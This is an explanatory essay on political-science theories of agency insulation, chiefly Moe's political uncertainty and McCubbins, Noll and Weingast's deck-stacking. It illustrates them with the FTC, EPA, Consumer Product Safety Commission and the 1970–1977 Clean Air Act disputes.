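# Why Governing Coalitions Insulate Agencies: Political Uncertainty and Deck-Stacking

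## What is an insulated agency, and why is it a puzzle?

An insulated agency is a public body whose design makes it hard for elected officials to change what it does. The usual example is the Federal Reserve, the U.S. central bank. Its seven governors serve fourteen-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for cause, and the bank does not depend on Congress for a yearly budget. Few agencies are this protected, but many have one or two similar features, all of which political scientists call insulation.

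These features are a puzzle because people in power have to vote for them. A majority that creates an agency could keep the right to fire its head, cut its budget and overrule its decisions, but it often passes a law that gives up some of this power. Two explanations have shaped the field since the late 1980s. The political scientist Terry Moe argues that politicians fear their opponents will soon hold the same powers. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue that politicians want to keep the agency's decisions in line with the bargain that created it.

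Insulation differs from delegation, which is simply handing a decision to an agency. Delegation is itself puzzling, since James Madison expected legislatures to seize power rather than give it away. Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, recounts how political scientists long explained it with an "abdication hypothesis". On this view, members of Congress want re-election more than control of policy, so they pass a vague law, take credit for its aims and let unelected officials take the blame for its costs. Postell objects that members keep trying to steer agencies afterwards, and agencies often respond, which is strange if the members have stopped caring. Blame-dodging would also explain only part of insulation, because it gives legislators some reason to keep their distance from an agency but no reason to write pages of statute prescribing how it must decide.

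### How an American agency comes about

Most major federal agencies begin as a bill, which must pass the House and the Senate and then get the president's signature (or two-thirds of both chambers, to override a veto). The enacting coalition consists of the legislators who voted for the bill, the president who signed it, and the allied groups whose support they needed. These people may want different things from the agency, and they may not trust each other. McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989) describe an agency's structure and procedures as an agreement that legislators and the president make in advance, so that neither can later move the agency away from what they agreed. A coalition may therefore be guarding against its own members as well as its opponents.

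By law, the president nominates the head of an ordinary department, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the president can fire that person at any time for any reason. Congress funds the department, usually a year at a time, and congressional committees can call the head in for questioning. The Office of Management and Budget, an arm of the White House, reviews the department's budget requests, proposals for new laws and major draft regulations. The Justice Department generally handles the department's lawsuits. To make a regulation, the department must normally publish a draft, take comments from the public and respond to them, and people harmed by the final rule can ask a court to strike it down.

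That leaves elected officials with plenty of handles. An insulating device takes one of them away, or makes it stiffer.

### The main devices

In *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, Selin (2013) coded fifty design features of 321 federal agencies and bureaus, working mostly from the statutes in force. She criticized scholars for reducing independence to a yes-or-no question about one kind of body, the multimember commission whose members serve fixed terms and are protected from dismissal. In her data, the features fall into two groups: limits on who may run an agency and limits on who may review its decisions, and an agency can have many limits of one kind but few of the other.

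The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is a good place to see the limits on leadership. Five commissioners run it, and they serve staggered seven-year terms, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) sets out. A fixed term that outlasts an election blocks a new president from treating every post as vacant on arrival. Staggering, which means that the terms end in different years, blocks anyone from replacing the whole board at once. How much this matters depends on the arithmetic. With five seats and seven-year terms, a president who simply waits for terms to run out fills about three seats in four years, which is already a majority. With the Federal Reserve's seven seats and fourteen-year terms the same patience yields two. (Early resignations speed things up in both cases.)

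A fixed term gives an official little protection if the president can end it early. For-cause removal protection prevents dismissal over policy disagreement by limiting the president to certain reasons, which in the FTC's statute are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down this protection for the FTC, but in a separate case the same day it kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors. Even before that ruling, the protection was a poor test of which agencies counted as independent. Selin found that the Federal Communications Commission, usually classed as an independent agency, had no such clause in its statute, while six bureaus inside cabinet departments had one.

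Many boards also have a rule on party balance. At the FTC, no more than three of the five commissioners may come from one party, which stops a president from filling every seat with allies. The president's party can still win votes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that it usually gets a bare majority on such bodies. The minority members can block action only if the law also requires a supermajority to act, or a quorum (a minimum number of members present) that the majority can't reach alone.

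The other devices limit review. Selin calls the power to appropriate funds arguably the most important tool Congress has over agencies, and some statutes let an agency collect and spend money outside the yearly appropriations, which keeps Congress from withholding money or threatening to. This exemption has a large effect on her measure of independence from review, which has a mean of zero across agencies and a standard deviation of one. The two highest scores in the government were 4.025 for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 3.819 for the Federal Reserve's board, both of which are exempt from appropriations.

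Exemption from White House review keeps the president's staff from delaying or rewriting a regulation before the public sees it. The independent regulatory commissions had this exemption for decades. Orrick's *Executive Order on Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2025) traces it through President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 and the order before that. Because the exemption was granted by executive order, a later president could withdraw it the same way. A White House order of February 2025 did so, requiring even "so-called independent agencies" to submit their significant rules for review. RegReport's *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies* (2025) notes that the order spared the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

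Detailed mandates, by contrast, leave officials in place but limit what they may decide. If Congress writes the standard into the law, a later agency head can't quietly adopt a looser one, and a deadline keeps the agency from never issuing the rule. According to de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, Moe counts detailed legislation among the chief insulating tools, along with hiring professionals who will defend their own autonomy and placing the agency in a friendly part of the government.

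Rights to sue help enforce all this. Politicians and agency heads can't ignore the law without consequence, because a group that loses out can bring in a judge whom neither of them controls. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies make decisions, provides many of the procedures for this. For decisions about a particular company's legal rights, a Cato Institute article explains, the act required courtlike hearings, written findings based on the record, and a route of appeal to the federal courts. Lawsuits are a less reliable safeguard than they seem, though. *Structural reform litigation*, a paper that models bargaining between agencies and the groups that sue them, finds that such suits can pull policy away from the statute even when the judges are neutral, because courts let the agency and the plaintiff negotiate the remedy without the legislature.

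### Insulated from whom?

People often say "independent" when they mean independent of the president. For-cause protection and exemption from White House review mainly provide this kind of independence. Congress has most reason to want them when the president's aims conflict with its own. Drawing on work by the political scientist David Lewis, Postell argues that agencies insulated in this way respond more to congressional direction than others do. *Trump v. Slaughter* repeats an older judicial remark that freedom from presidential oversight often brings only "increased subservience to congressional direction". Selin also found, surprisingly, that agencies with the marks of independence tended to have inspectors general, who report to Congress on an agency twice a year. She suggests that Congress uses such channels to monitor agencies that are otherwise hard to watch.

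Funding an agency outside appropriations mainly limits Congress's control. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has been a fairly pure case since 2020, when the Supreme Court held that the president may fire its director at will. The appropriations committees still don't set its budget. The Federal Reserve is insulated from both the president and Congress. Detailed mandates and rights to sue also limit both, because they bind the agency to a statute that neither the president nor a congressional committee can change alone.

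A new statute can alter it and can abolish every other device as well. As Lewis writes in a passage Postell quotes, "If new legislation can be passed, then all attempts at insulating are useless." Insulation survives in the United States because of the number of veto points, meaning the actors or stages that can block a change to existing law. A repeal bill can fail in committee or on the floor of either chamber, or the president can veto it. By the time repeal is proposed, the agency also has clients and allies who will fight for it. A law that was hard to pass therefore tends to be even harder to undo, and the legislators who write it know this.

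### Two ways for policy to drift

Once the law is in force, policy can depart from the original bargain for two reasons. Bureaucratic drift happens when the agency pursues its own aims. *A Race for the Regs*, an article on statutory deadlines, treats it as a basic danger of delegation, since an agency with authority can make policies that the lawmakers did not want. Coalitional drift happens when different politicians take control of the agency and use it for their own ends. In a 1989 commentary on McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued that an enacting coalition has to worry about later coalitions as well as about bureaucrats.

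Suppose a legislature creates a River Board to limit fertiliser in rivers, and the coalition behind it settles on a limit of about 10 milligrams per litre after bargaining between cities and farm districts. The board's chemists care more about fish than the coalition did, so they set the limit at 6. The same politicians are still in office and are annoyed by this bureaucratic drift. Now suppose the chemists set the limit at 10, as the coalition wanted. Two years later the farm party wins the election and appoints its own people to the board, and the limit goes up to 20. This is coalitional drift, since the change came from the election while the chemists' views stayed the same.

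Protecting against one kind of drift makes it harder to prevent the other. If the coalition keeps the power to fire board members and cut their budget, it can move the limit from 6 back to 10, but the farm party inherits those powers and uses them to reach 20. If the coalition gives the powers up, the farm party can't reach 20, but nobody can do much about the chemists setting the limit at 6. Politicians who expect to stay in office would therefore keep the powers, while those who expect to lose might well accept 6 to avoid 20. They could also write 10 into the statute, which blocks both kinds of drift but leaves the limit at 10 when the science changes.

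*Delegation and Discretion in Anticipation of Coalitional Drift* (2009), which uses American trade laws from 1890 to 1990, proposes that real legislators do look that far ahead. The freedom that Congress gives an agency may therefore depend both on who controls Congress and the White House now and on who lawmakers expect to control them next.

### The older answers

Moe was arguing against an older view in public administration that politics and administration are separate jobs. Elected officials choose the policy, and administrators carry it out impartially and well. If so, an agency's structure should follow from its task, much as a firm's does, and the best design is the most efficient one. According to de Figueiredo, scholars in this tradition wanted public organizations to copy private ones.

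But many agencies look badly designed for their tasks. A five-member board with a built-in opposition makes decisions slowly, and the Congressional Research Service warns that quorum and supermajority rules may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all. The efficiency view can plausibly justify slow decisions where mistakes do serious harm, as in central banking. It is less helpful in explaining why the FTC enforces competition law through a board while the Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforces much of the same law under a single official whom the president can fire. The two agencies' tasks are nearly the same, so the task can't explain the difference in design.

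The expertise account is more plausible. It holds that independent commissions exist so that specialists can work undisturbed. Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC commissioner whose dismissal led to the 2026 ruling, said in an interview quoted by Texas Standard that independence lets boards decide "on the merits, about the facts". Some statutes plainly reflect this aim. Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for instance, must be respected experts in nuclear safety. Expertise also appears to affect delegation. In a study of more than 250 major bills, summarised by Postell, David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress was more willing to delegate when a policy required a lot of information.

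But the need for experts explains why lawmakers delegate a decision better than it explains the rules they attach to it. The law that requires nuclear experts also bars more than three of them from belonging to the same party, a limit that has nothing to do with expertise. Detailed mandates, deadlines and lawsuits fit the explanation even less well, because they restrict the experts' discretion. In Postell's summary, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that lawmakers choose procedures not only to bring in expertise or make decisions fairer, but also to influence what an agency later decides.

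## Why would today's winners limit their own control?

Terry Moe, of Stanford University, approached this question by asking who wanted each part of an agency's design. He answered it in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, and developed his answer in papers of 1990 and 1991. He argued that interest groups, such as environmental associations, unions and trade bodies, care most about structure, and that politicians mostly supply what these groups demand. He wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective," according to Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of graduate students' notes that quotes the chapter page by page.

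Moe accepts that good design calls for some autonomy. Even a group with no opponents would know less about the work than the agency's staff, so it couldn't get the right results just by writing rules. It would look for professionals, whose training makes them predictable, and leave them reasonable freedom. This agrees with the expertise account, but Moe wants to explain why real agencies look so different from the one this group would build.

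### Authority without an owner

Moe's argument begins with property. Someone who builds a factory can keep it or sell it, and a rival who wants it has to pay. A group that gets a legislature to build an agency has no such protection. It may design the agency as it likes, but "it does not own what it creates", as Moe wrote in 1991 in a passage that de Figueiredo quotes. If its opponents win the next election, they gain the full legal right to redirect or wreck the agency without compensating the founders. According to *Williamson (1999)*, a summary of an article by the economist Oliver Williamson, Moe also pointed out in 1990 that political actors cannot sell their rights to exercise authority, so the founders cannot sell their control before an election.

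The next people to hold power may well be hostile to the agency, because they never agreed to it. A new pollution agency, for example, forces costs on factory owners who fought against it, and they have good reason to dismantle it when they get the chance. Moe complained that economists who study institutions treat them as agreements from which everyone gains. In a 1990 article, he called political institutions "weapons of coercion and redistribution".

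Moe's other premise is that American laws are durable. The veto points that protect a statute also make it hard to pass one, so a group may wait decades for its opportunity. Moe and Michael Caldwell wrote in 1994 that once a deal became law, its survival was "virtually guaranteed", at least outside parliamentary systems.

Elections change who runs an agency much more easily than they change its statute. A group that expects to lose power can therefore protect itself by writing decisions into the statute instead of leaving them to officials, even though this limits its own control now. It will accept a clumsier agency for that protection. Moe wrote in 1990, in a passage that also appears in de Figueiredo, that political uncertainty leads the winning group to choose "structural designs it would never favor on technical grounds alone".

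As an invented example, suppose the cities have just won their River Board. A flexible board is worth 10 a year to them when their allies run it and nothing when the farm party does. A rigid board is worth 6 a year whoever is in charge. If the cities expect to govern half the time, the flexible board is worth an average of 5 a year, so they should choose the rigid one. If they expect to govern 90% of the time, the flexible board is worth 9, so they should choose that instead. The two designs are worth the same if the cities expect to govern 60% of the time.

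### What the devices cost

Moe names five ways a winning group can protect its agency. All of them also reduce the group's own control while its friends are still in office.

A detailed statute rigidly restricts what the agency may do and how it may decide. These restrictions also bind the winners' own appointees, so the cities' allies on the River Board could not tighten a fertiliser limit that the cities had written into law.

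The group can also ask for more professional staff and fewer political appointees. It would want professionals even if it were sure of keeping power, because they are predictable. The risk of losing power gives it another reason, since professionals resist political interference. They will resist the group's own interference too, so the group accepts more bureaucratic drift in exchange for protection from coalitional drift.

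Opposing formal oversight involves a similar tradeoff. Reporting duties and review powers would help hostile politicians interfere with the agency later, but they would also help friendly politicians discover its mistakes now.

Moe calls the fourth device "a safe location in the scheme of government". For example, a new pollution office might be safer outside a department that promotes industry. But this may separate the office from laboratories or inspectors it needs, and a designer who thought only about the work might have kept them together.

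Finally, the group can give courts a larger role, so that it can still enforce the statute after losing an election. But lawsuits are slow, and the group's opponents can bring them too. Moe expects opponents to ask for rights to present evidence, appeal decisions and cause delay, among their conditions for letting the agency exist. This makes his theory harder to test, because an elaborate procedure could be a protection the winners wanted or an obstacle the losers demanded, and it is often impossible to tell which from the statute alone.

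### Why presidents are different

Legislators give up some of their own power when they insulate an agency, and Moe argues that they accept this because they don't value this kind of power very much. The winning group presses them to put its victory out of political reach, and in a passage that de Figueiredo quotes, Moe says that Congress builds what the groups ask for, "however grotesque the pieces". Serious oversight also takes time that legislators could spend on something more useful to them. And if they keep the power to change an agency's policy, both sides will repeatedly demand that they use it. They prefer "particularized control", roughly the ability to do specific favours for particular people.

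Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, assume that legislators want re-election, but point out that this motive can't explain how presidents behave in their second term, when they can't run again. They argue that presidents care more about being remembered as strong and effective leaders. The public also blames presidents for failures across the whole government. Both pressures make presidents want control and make them harder for any single group to win over. Presidents want a coherent bureaucracy run from the centre, which is close to the textbook ideal that interest groups keep undermining.

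This makes even a friendly president a threat to a group that has just won an agency. The president may share the group's goals and still want to trade them off against the budget or economic growth. Presidents can also act without a new law. Wikisum's notes on a 1985 essay by Moe describe how they move policy decisions into the White House and fill agencies with political appointees. They can also issue executive orders. Howell and Lewis (2002) add that presidents often create agencies on their own authority when Congress won't create the ones they want.

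Moe and Howell use a simple model to show why such moves tend to last. Suppose, for illustration, that policy runs from 0 to 10, with the current policy at 2, the middle member of Congress at 5 and the president at 9. In ordinary lawmaking, Congress passes a bill setting policy at 5, and the president signs it because 5 is closer to 9 than 2 is. Now suppose the president acts first, and a third of Congress, just enough to uphold a veto, prefers 7 or higher. The president moves policy to 7 by executive order. Most members would like to bring it back to 5, but the president vetoes their bill and that third upholds the veto. If the president had moved policy to 9, some of that third would have joined a vote to pull it back.

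Presidents' power to act unilaterally complicates the premise that law is hard to change. The veto points that make a group's statute hard to repeal also make it hard to overturn presidential orders that work around it. According to Moe and Howell, presidents draw this power from ambiguity about what they may do, and they risk reversal if they push too far. A group therefore has another reason to ask for a detailed statute, which leaves less ambiguity to exploit. But Moe and Howell presented all this as theory, and were still collecting the data on presidential orders they planned to use to test it.

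Moe treats the founding of an agency as the start of a long contest over its structure. Opponents look for chances to add features that slow the agency down or open it to outside control, and the founding group has to keep defending it. Presidents try to fit the agency into their wider plans, and its career staff try to make their own future more secure. Moe still expects the original choices to matter most, because later players must work around a statute they usually can't replace.

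### The Environmental Protection Agency

President Nixon established the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, and its basic form suited a president. According to The Regulatory Review, an online publication about regulation, the agency has a single administrator whom the president can dismiss at will. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast recount in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that Congress then passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which moved air pollution control from the Public Health Service to the EPA.

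The statutes that the EPA enforces show the influence of a different group, reformers of the 1960s and 1970s who had read political scientists' arguments that older agencies, such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, had come to serve the industries they regulated. *Strange Bedfellows* (1998) credits these reformers with many distinctive features of environmental law, including detailed rules, strict deadlines, close judicial review and citizen suits, which let private people sue to enforce the law. Moe argues that winners who fear losing power should want nearly all of these features.

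These features let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, get court rulings against the EPA without first winning over the president or the agency's administrator. *Growing Up* (1989) cites examples from 1973. One ruling required the EPA to decide whether to regulate lead in gasoline. Another held that the Clean Air Act called for plans to control land use and transportation.

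Presidents added their own controls over the EPA. Moe and Howell list White House review of regulations among the major changes presidents have made unilaterally, and the EPA, as an ordinary executive agency, had to submit to it. The deadlines and lawsuits came from environmental reformers and their allies in Congress. Moe called the result "a confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy" that matched nobody's idea of an effective agency.

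The reformers' fears don't quite match political uncertainty in the sense of losing power to opponents. Members of both parties drafted the 1970 law, and Manheim (2023), in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*, writes that they feared industry's economic and political power over regulators. Industry could use that power even if the same politicians stayed in office. This fear fits Moe's focus on groups better than it would fit a theory about parties, but it is broader than the fear of losing an election.

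A wish to avoid blame could also produce some of the same features. Congress ordered that the air meet a health-based standard for lead by May 1976 and told the EPA to write the rules. In the Cato Institute's *EPA's Faustian Bargain*, an environmentalist recalls the belief that only an expert agency insulated from politics would do the right thing. But the article also argues that Congress took credit for the goal and left the EPA to take the blame for the difficult steps. This old account of delegation can explain a strict deadline that somebody else has to meet, but it less easily explains why Congress would invite citizens to sue.

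The statutes also left presidents some control. *The Environmental Protection Agency's Role in U.S. Climate Policy* describes how presidents can still read a law broadly or narrowly, choose stronger or weaker rules and decide how strictly to enforce them. It attributes the EPA's back-and-forth shifts on climate change partly to this freedom.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) began with a different kind of sponsor, a temporary body called the National Commission on Product Safety, which had studied injuries from household products. According to Consumer Federation of America's *The Consumer Product Safety Commission*, the temporary body found that lawsuits, local rules, industry self-regulation and earlier federal laws were all failing to protect the public, and it proposed a new federal commission. At a U.S. Senate hearing, a member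 of the responsible committee called the proposals bold and said they were what the committee had wanted. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Act in 1972, and Nixon signed it.

As proposed, the act set up a bipartisan, independent commission whose members could lose their posts only for good cause. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Regulation of Consumer Product Safety* (2026) quotes the lawmakers' hope that the agency would be "unfettered by political dictates, self-interested industry pressure or blind consumer zeal". The mention of consumer zeal suggests that consumer advocates did not write the terms alone.

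The commission's procedures also look like the work of more than one side. The law set tight deadlines for writing safety standards, which suit a winning group that worries about an agency doing nothing. It also made the commission rely on offers from outside groups to draft the standards. Which side this rule served is less clear, because consumer groups could use it to get standards started, but trade associations had the engineers and could use it to shape or slow them. In Moe's scheme, an agency's opponents ask for formal rights to take part in its decisions, so he would have reason to suspect that business was behind the rule.

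The commission issued few standards under these rules, whoever wanted them. Its first chairman predicted twenty mandatory standards a year, and it later planned a hundred between 1977 and 1982. Regulation's *Back-Door Rulemaking* (1984) reports that it had issued three by 1978. Congress loosened the deadlines and the rule on outside offers that year, but in 1981 it required the commission to accept a voluntary industry standard if the standard was likely to reduce the risk significantly, according to Claims Journal (2007).

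The Reagan administration also made deep cuts. The Christian Science Monitor's *Time to Strengthen Consumer Protection* reports that staff fell from 975 to 519, the budget from $42 million to $34.5 million, and the number of area offices from fourteen to three. The cuts didn't require firing a commissioner. The 1972 act had protected the agency's leaders but left its funding in the yearly budget, where a new president and Congress could easily cut it.

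Even the protection for leaders did less than its designers might have hoped. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1987) that long terms had not brought stable leadership and that independence had not shielded the agency from political or economic pressure. In related testimony, it said the commission could benefit from a single administrator instead.

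Moe concluded that the CPSC's structure had served as "a means of political attack and defense". The events of 1981 support him on one point, since consumer groups were right to expect their opponents to come back. But the same events count against his claim that law lasts, because Congress rewrote important parts of the act twice within its first nine years.

### Groups that rarely win

De Figueiredo objects to the choice of cases. Before the 1970s, environmentalists and consumer advocates had almost no power in Washington, so when they won it, they had good reason to expect to lose it again. They would therefore give up a lot of present control to keep some for later. In the River Board example, a group that expects to govern one year in five gets only 2 a year from the flexible board, so it would prefer a rigid board worth 3, and certainly one worth 6.

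Moe doesn't examine what big business would have done in the same position. A group that usually wins would have to accept the drawbacks of insulation every year but would seldom need the protection, so it might sensibly keep its agency flexible and put up with occasional losses. De Figueiredo objects more broadly that Moe treats political uncertainty as a given, when it varies. Business faced little risk from environmentalists before the Second World War, but power often shifted between business and labour.

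De Figueiredo says that Moe used the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to illustrate compromise, not uncertainty. That is a little unfair, since Wikisum quotes Moe attributing some of the agency's "awkward agency-forcing mechanisms" to labour's own political uncertainty. Unions were an established group with a real chance of winning again, so the pattern may extend beyond newcomers, though this case is not evidence about groups that almost always win.

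Much of the theory survives the objection. De Figueiredo defines political uncertainty as how close the contest is to even, and his formal model leads him to reject the idea that more uncertainty always means more insulation. But he adds in a footnote that Moe's intuition holds if uncertainty means a falling chance of winning. On that reading, the EPA and the CPSC are fair evidence that groups that expect to lose power will accept designs with drawbacks to protect what they have won, but poor evidence that every winner will.

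When business regained influence in the 1980s, its allies weakened the CPSC through budget cuts and an amendment that favoured industry's own standards. This hints that a group that usually wins, and so has little to fear from the next election, might well prefer such direct methods, although weakening an opponent's agency is a different problem from designing your own.

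## How can procedures stack the deck for a law's supporters?

While Moe's winners worry about the next election, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast studied bureaucratic drift. Drift can happen even if every politician stays in office, because an agency knows more about its work than the politicians who created it. In articles of 1987 and 1989, they argued that lawmakers guard against drift by choosing procedures that tilt an agency's decisions towards the groups the law's supporters want to help. Political scientists call this deck-stacking.

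The 1987 article argues that lawmakers write much of administrative law for the purpose of "helping elected politicians retain control of policymaking", as quoted in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*. Politicians can keep control by watching an agency closely, but that takes up their time. In 1984, McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz had described a method that takes less time. Congress can rely on "fire alarms" instead of sending out "police patrols" to look for trouble. It gives the groups that benefit from a law the means to notice when the agency strays, then waits for them to complain. Complaints only help if politicians can act on them, and the 1989 article argues that they often can't.

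### Why punishment comes too late

Suppose a law has to settle two questions, such as how strictly to limit pollution and how far to protect existing factories from newer rivals. Every possible policy is then a point on a map, and each politician likes a policy less the farther it lies from their favourite point. McCubbins and colleagues treat each chamber as if it had a single view, so the favourite points of the House, the Senate and the president form a triangle. A new law needs the agreement of all three, because the model leaves out veto overrides.

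Suppose policies are points on a map. The Senate's favourite policy is 8 miles east of the president's, and the House's is 4 miles east and 8 miles north of the president's. The policy in force before the law is more than 5 miles from each of these favourites, so all three want a change. They bargain and settle on a point 4 miles east and 3 miles north of the president's favourite, which is exactly 5 miles from each of the three favourites.

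Now suppose the agency carries out a slightly different policy, 3 miles east and 2 miles north. The president is pleased, since policy is now only 3.6 miles from the signpost. The Senate is 5.4 miles away and the House 6.1, so both chambers want the original bargain back, but the president vetoes their bill. Any move from the bargain to another point inside the triangle brings policy closer to at least one of the three corners, and whoever gains will block the correction. The agency can therefore carry out any policy inside the triangle without new legislation reversing it.

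Politicians can overrule an agency that moves policy outside the triangle, but they still can't restore the original bargain. Suppose the agency moves policy to a point 3 miles south of the signpost. All three politicians would gain from a move back north, so they can agree on a new law. But the president is only 3 miles from the agency's policy and will reject any bill farther away than that, including the original bargain, which is 5 miles away. The new law will therefore suit the president better than the old one did.

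This happens because the terms of a bargain depend on what each side gets if there is no deal. When the agency changes the current policy, it changes those terms, even if it has persuaded nobody.

Something similar can happen inside a single chamber. In another version of the model, a committee decides which bill comes to a vote and needs the support of one of two other members. It makes its original deal with one of them, but after the agency moves policy, its best available deal may be with the other. Both the committee and its original partner can then end up worse off than under the original deal.

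Politicians usually have more power over agencies than the model implies. It assumes that the agency and the politicians interact only once, and McCubbins and colleagues note that repeated dealings would produce more complicated results. An agency that needs money from both chambers every year has good reason not to anger either. The president can also dismiss the heads of most agencies without asking Congress, so McCubbins and colleagues expect Congress to care more about procedures than presidents do.

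Even so, all three have reasons to restrain the agency in advance. Each might gain from drift, but none knows beforehand which of them will. If they leave the agency free, they will all spend effort lobbying it, and much of that effort will cancel out. The agency could also choose which of them to favour and demand something in return. So they may all accept rules that limit their own later meddling along with the agency's freedom.

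### What the coalition can build in

Writing an answer such as the River Board's limit of 10 into the law works badly when the technical facts keep changing. McCubbins and colleagues say that even then, lawmakers know which groups they want the agency to listen to and can choose procedures that make it listen. They predict that agencies will have three features as a result.

One way is mirroring, in which the groups that were active in the fight over the law should get a place in the agency's procedures, so that the agency faces pressures like those Congress faced when it passed the law. Each group can then defend its part of the bargain.

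Deck-stacking goes further by giving some of these groups an advantage over others. Among the people the policy significantly affects, it should favour those the coalition wanted to help. This is slightly in tension with mirroring, since a group that fought hard against the law also took an active part in the debate.

The article calls the last feature "autopilot". If the favoured groups change their minds, the agency's policy should change with them, without a new law. Suppose the cities gave themselves a strong position in the River Board's procedures because they wanted cleaner drinking water. Twenty years later they have better treatment plants and care more about cheap food. They stop pressing for tight fertiliser limits, and the board loosens the limits. The cities' allies in the legislature have no reason to object, because the voters they were protecting no longer mind. On this theory,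 drift matters only if it hurts a coalition member's constituents.

Lawmakers can favor a law's supporters by choosing who bears the burden of proof. When the article appeared, American law required a company to prove that a drug was safe before selling it, but required the government to prove that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. If tests of 100 new products showed that 20 were safe and 10 were dangerous, and left doubt about the other 70, the drug rule would allow 20 to be sold and the chemical rule would allow 90. On the same evidence, the drug rule helps people who fear the products, while the chemical rule helps the companies that make them. Lawmakers can choose between these rules without knowing anything about a particular product.

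Procedures can also affect whose information an agency relies on. An agency with its own research budget can gather evidence itself, and it may also have money to help poorly organised groups take part in its hearings. If the courts will uphold any decision that isn't "arbitrary and capricious", it can act on the evidence it has. An agency with little money and a stricter standard of review has to depend on whoever can supply evidence that will survive in court, often the industry it regulates. Established companies hold much of the relevant information and have enough at stake to pay for long proceedings, while factories not yet built have no one to represent them. McCubbins and colleagues therefore expect elaborate procedures to favour established companies.

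Congress can also require information that helps the other side. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz (2015), in *Democratic Rulemaking*, cite the duty to prepare environmental impact statements, which gives environmental groups grounds for challenging an agency that ignores them. (This is John de Figueiredo, and not the Rui de Figueiredo who modelled political uncertainty.)

In this theory, delay can help a law's supporters. The most formal procedure for making regulations adds a trial-like hearing to the usual draft and comments, where the parties can cross-examine each other's witnesses. The agency must then explain in writing why it rejected the alternatives. These steps give affected groups time to raise the alarm while the original bargain is still in force and before the new policy gains supporters of its own.

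Congress can then stop the agency by adding a rider, a clause that forbids it to spend money on the proposed change, to a spending bill. Because spending bills cover many programmes, a member who would have gained from one agency's drift may accept the rider if the same bill stops another agency from drifting in a direction the member opposes. The president could veto the rider only by vetoing the whole spending bill.

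Congress can also set up fire alarms by ordering outsiders to study the agency's work. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 required the EPA, when it proposed certain rules, to explain any important departure from the advice of the National Academy of Sciences or a scientific review committee. An opponent could use that advice against the agency in court. The same law created a committee on halocarbons, a group of gases used in aerosol cans, and told it to report to Congress rather than to the EPA. Members who worried about the cosmetics industry also got a study from the Secretary of Labor on the effects of banning these gases.

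The political scientist Kathleen Bawn argued in 1995 that a coalition is uncertain both about what the agency will do and about which regulation would work best. In Wikisum's summary, reducing one uncertainty means accepting more of the other. An agency that must defer to chosen groups is more predictable but less free to follow its own experts.

### The Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1977

The authors' main case is air pollution, where a court rather than the agency changed the policy. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act told the EPA to set national standards for air quality. The EPA decided that Congress had wanted one uniform standard, so places with cleaner air could become somewhat dirtier as long as they still met it. The environmental group Sierra Club sued, and in 1972 a federal judge ruled that the EPA had to reject any state plan that allowed clean air to deteriorate significantly.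 The Supreme Court split evenly the next year, which left the ruling in place.

In 1974 the EPA issued rules that divided areas with clean air into three classes. In the strictest, almost any worsening of the air counted as significant. In the second, states could allow the pollution that comes with moderate growth, and in the loosest, they could let the air worsen until it reached the national standard.

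McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress never intended this requirement. The judge relied on five pieces of legislative history, and by their count only one both came from Congress and predated the law. The Nixon administration asked Congress to remove the requirement. Congress argued about it for years, and the law it finally passed in 1977 differed little in substance from the EPA's 1974 rules.

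One explanation for this strange result comes from the spatial model. Many House members came from old industrial districts and feared that factories would move to places with clean air and looser rules. In 1977, 22 of the 43 members of the House committee responsible for the act came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest, compared with only 2 of the 15 on the Senate committee. Nine of the committee's senators came from largely rural states that wanted new industry. The court's ruling meant that a new plant would face almost as demanding controls in a clean area as in a dirty one, so companies had less reason to move. The House had gained from the ruling, and the Senate and the president could not undo it without the House.

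The authors infer what each chamber wanted partly from the places its members represented, then check this against the bills each chamber wrote. They conclude that the House wanted tougher rules than the Senate, which they admit is controversial because many people had thought the opposite. They reach this ranking by giving weight to long-term standards and to the many exemptions in the Senate's bills. Their theory also makes it hard to show that Congress wanted the policy all along, because they treat its vote for rules like the court's as a sign that it couldn't agree on anything else. The years of argument suggest that the ruling came as a surprise, but they could also mean that members had left the question open in 1970 because they disagreed about it.

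The fight over procedures is better evidence. Since neither chamber could get its own policy, each tried to change how the EPA made decisions. The House wanted courts to require "substantial evidence" for the agency's rules, a stricter test than before. It also wanted to let people cross-examine witnesses at hearings. Groups representing established industries supported most of these changes, as the theory predicts. The Senate refused the new test and allowed only written rebuttals. It accepted some extra paperwork but insisted on exempting the EPA's reviews of state plans. Those plans contained most of the rules for existing factories, so a procedural advantage there would have helped those factories most.

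The chambers also disagreed about who should represent the EPA in court. The Justice Department had that job, and because it is close to the president, it could weaken a rule the president disliked by defending it badly. The House wanted the EPA to use its own lawyers in most cases. In the end the Justice Department kept overall control, and the EPA's lawyers got a formal role in planning the cases.

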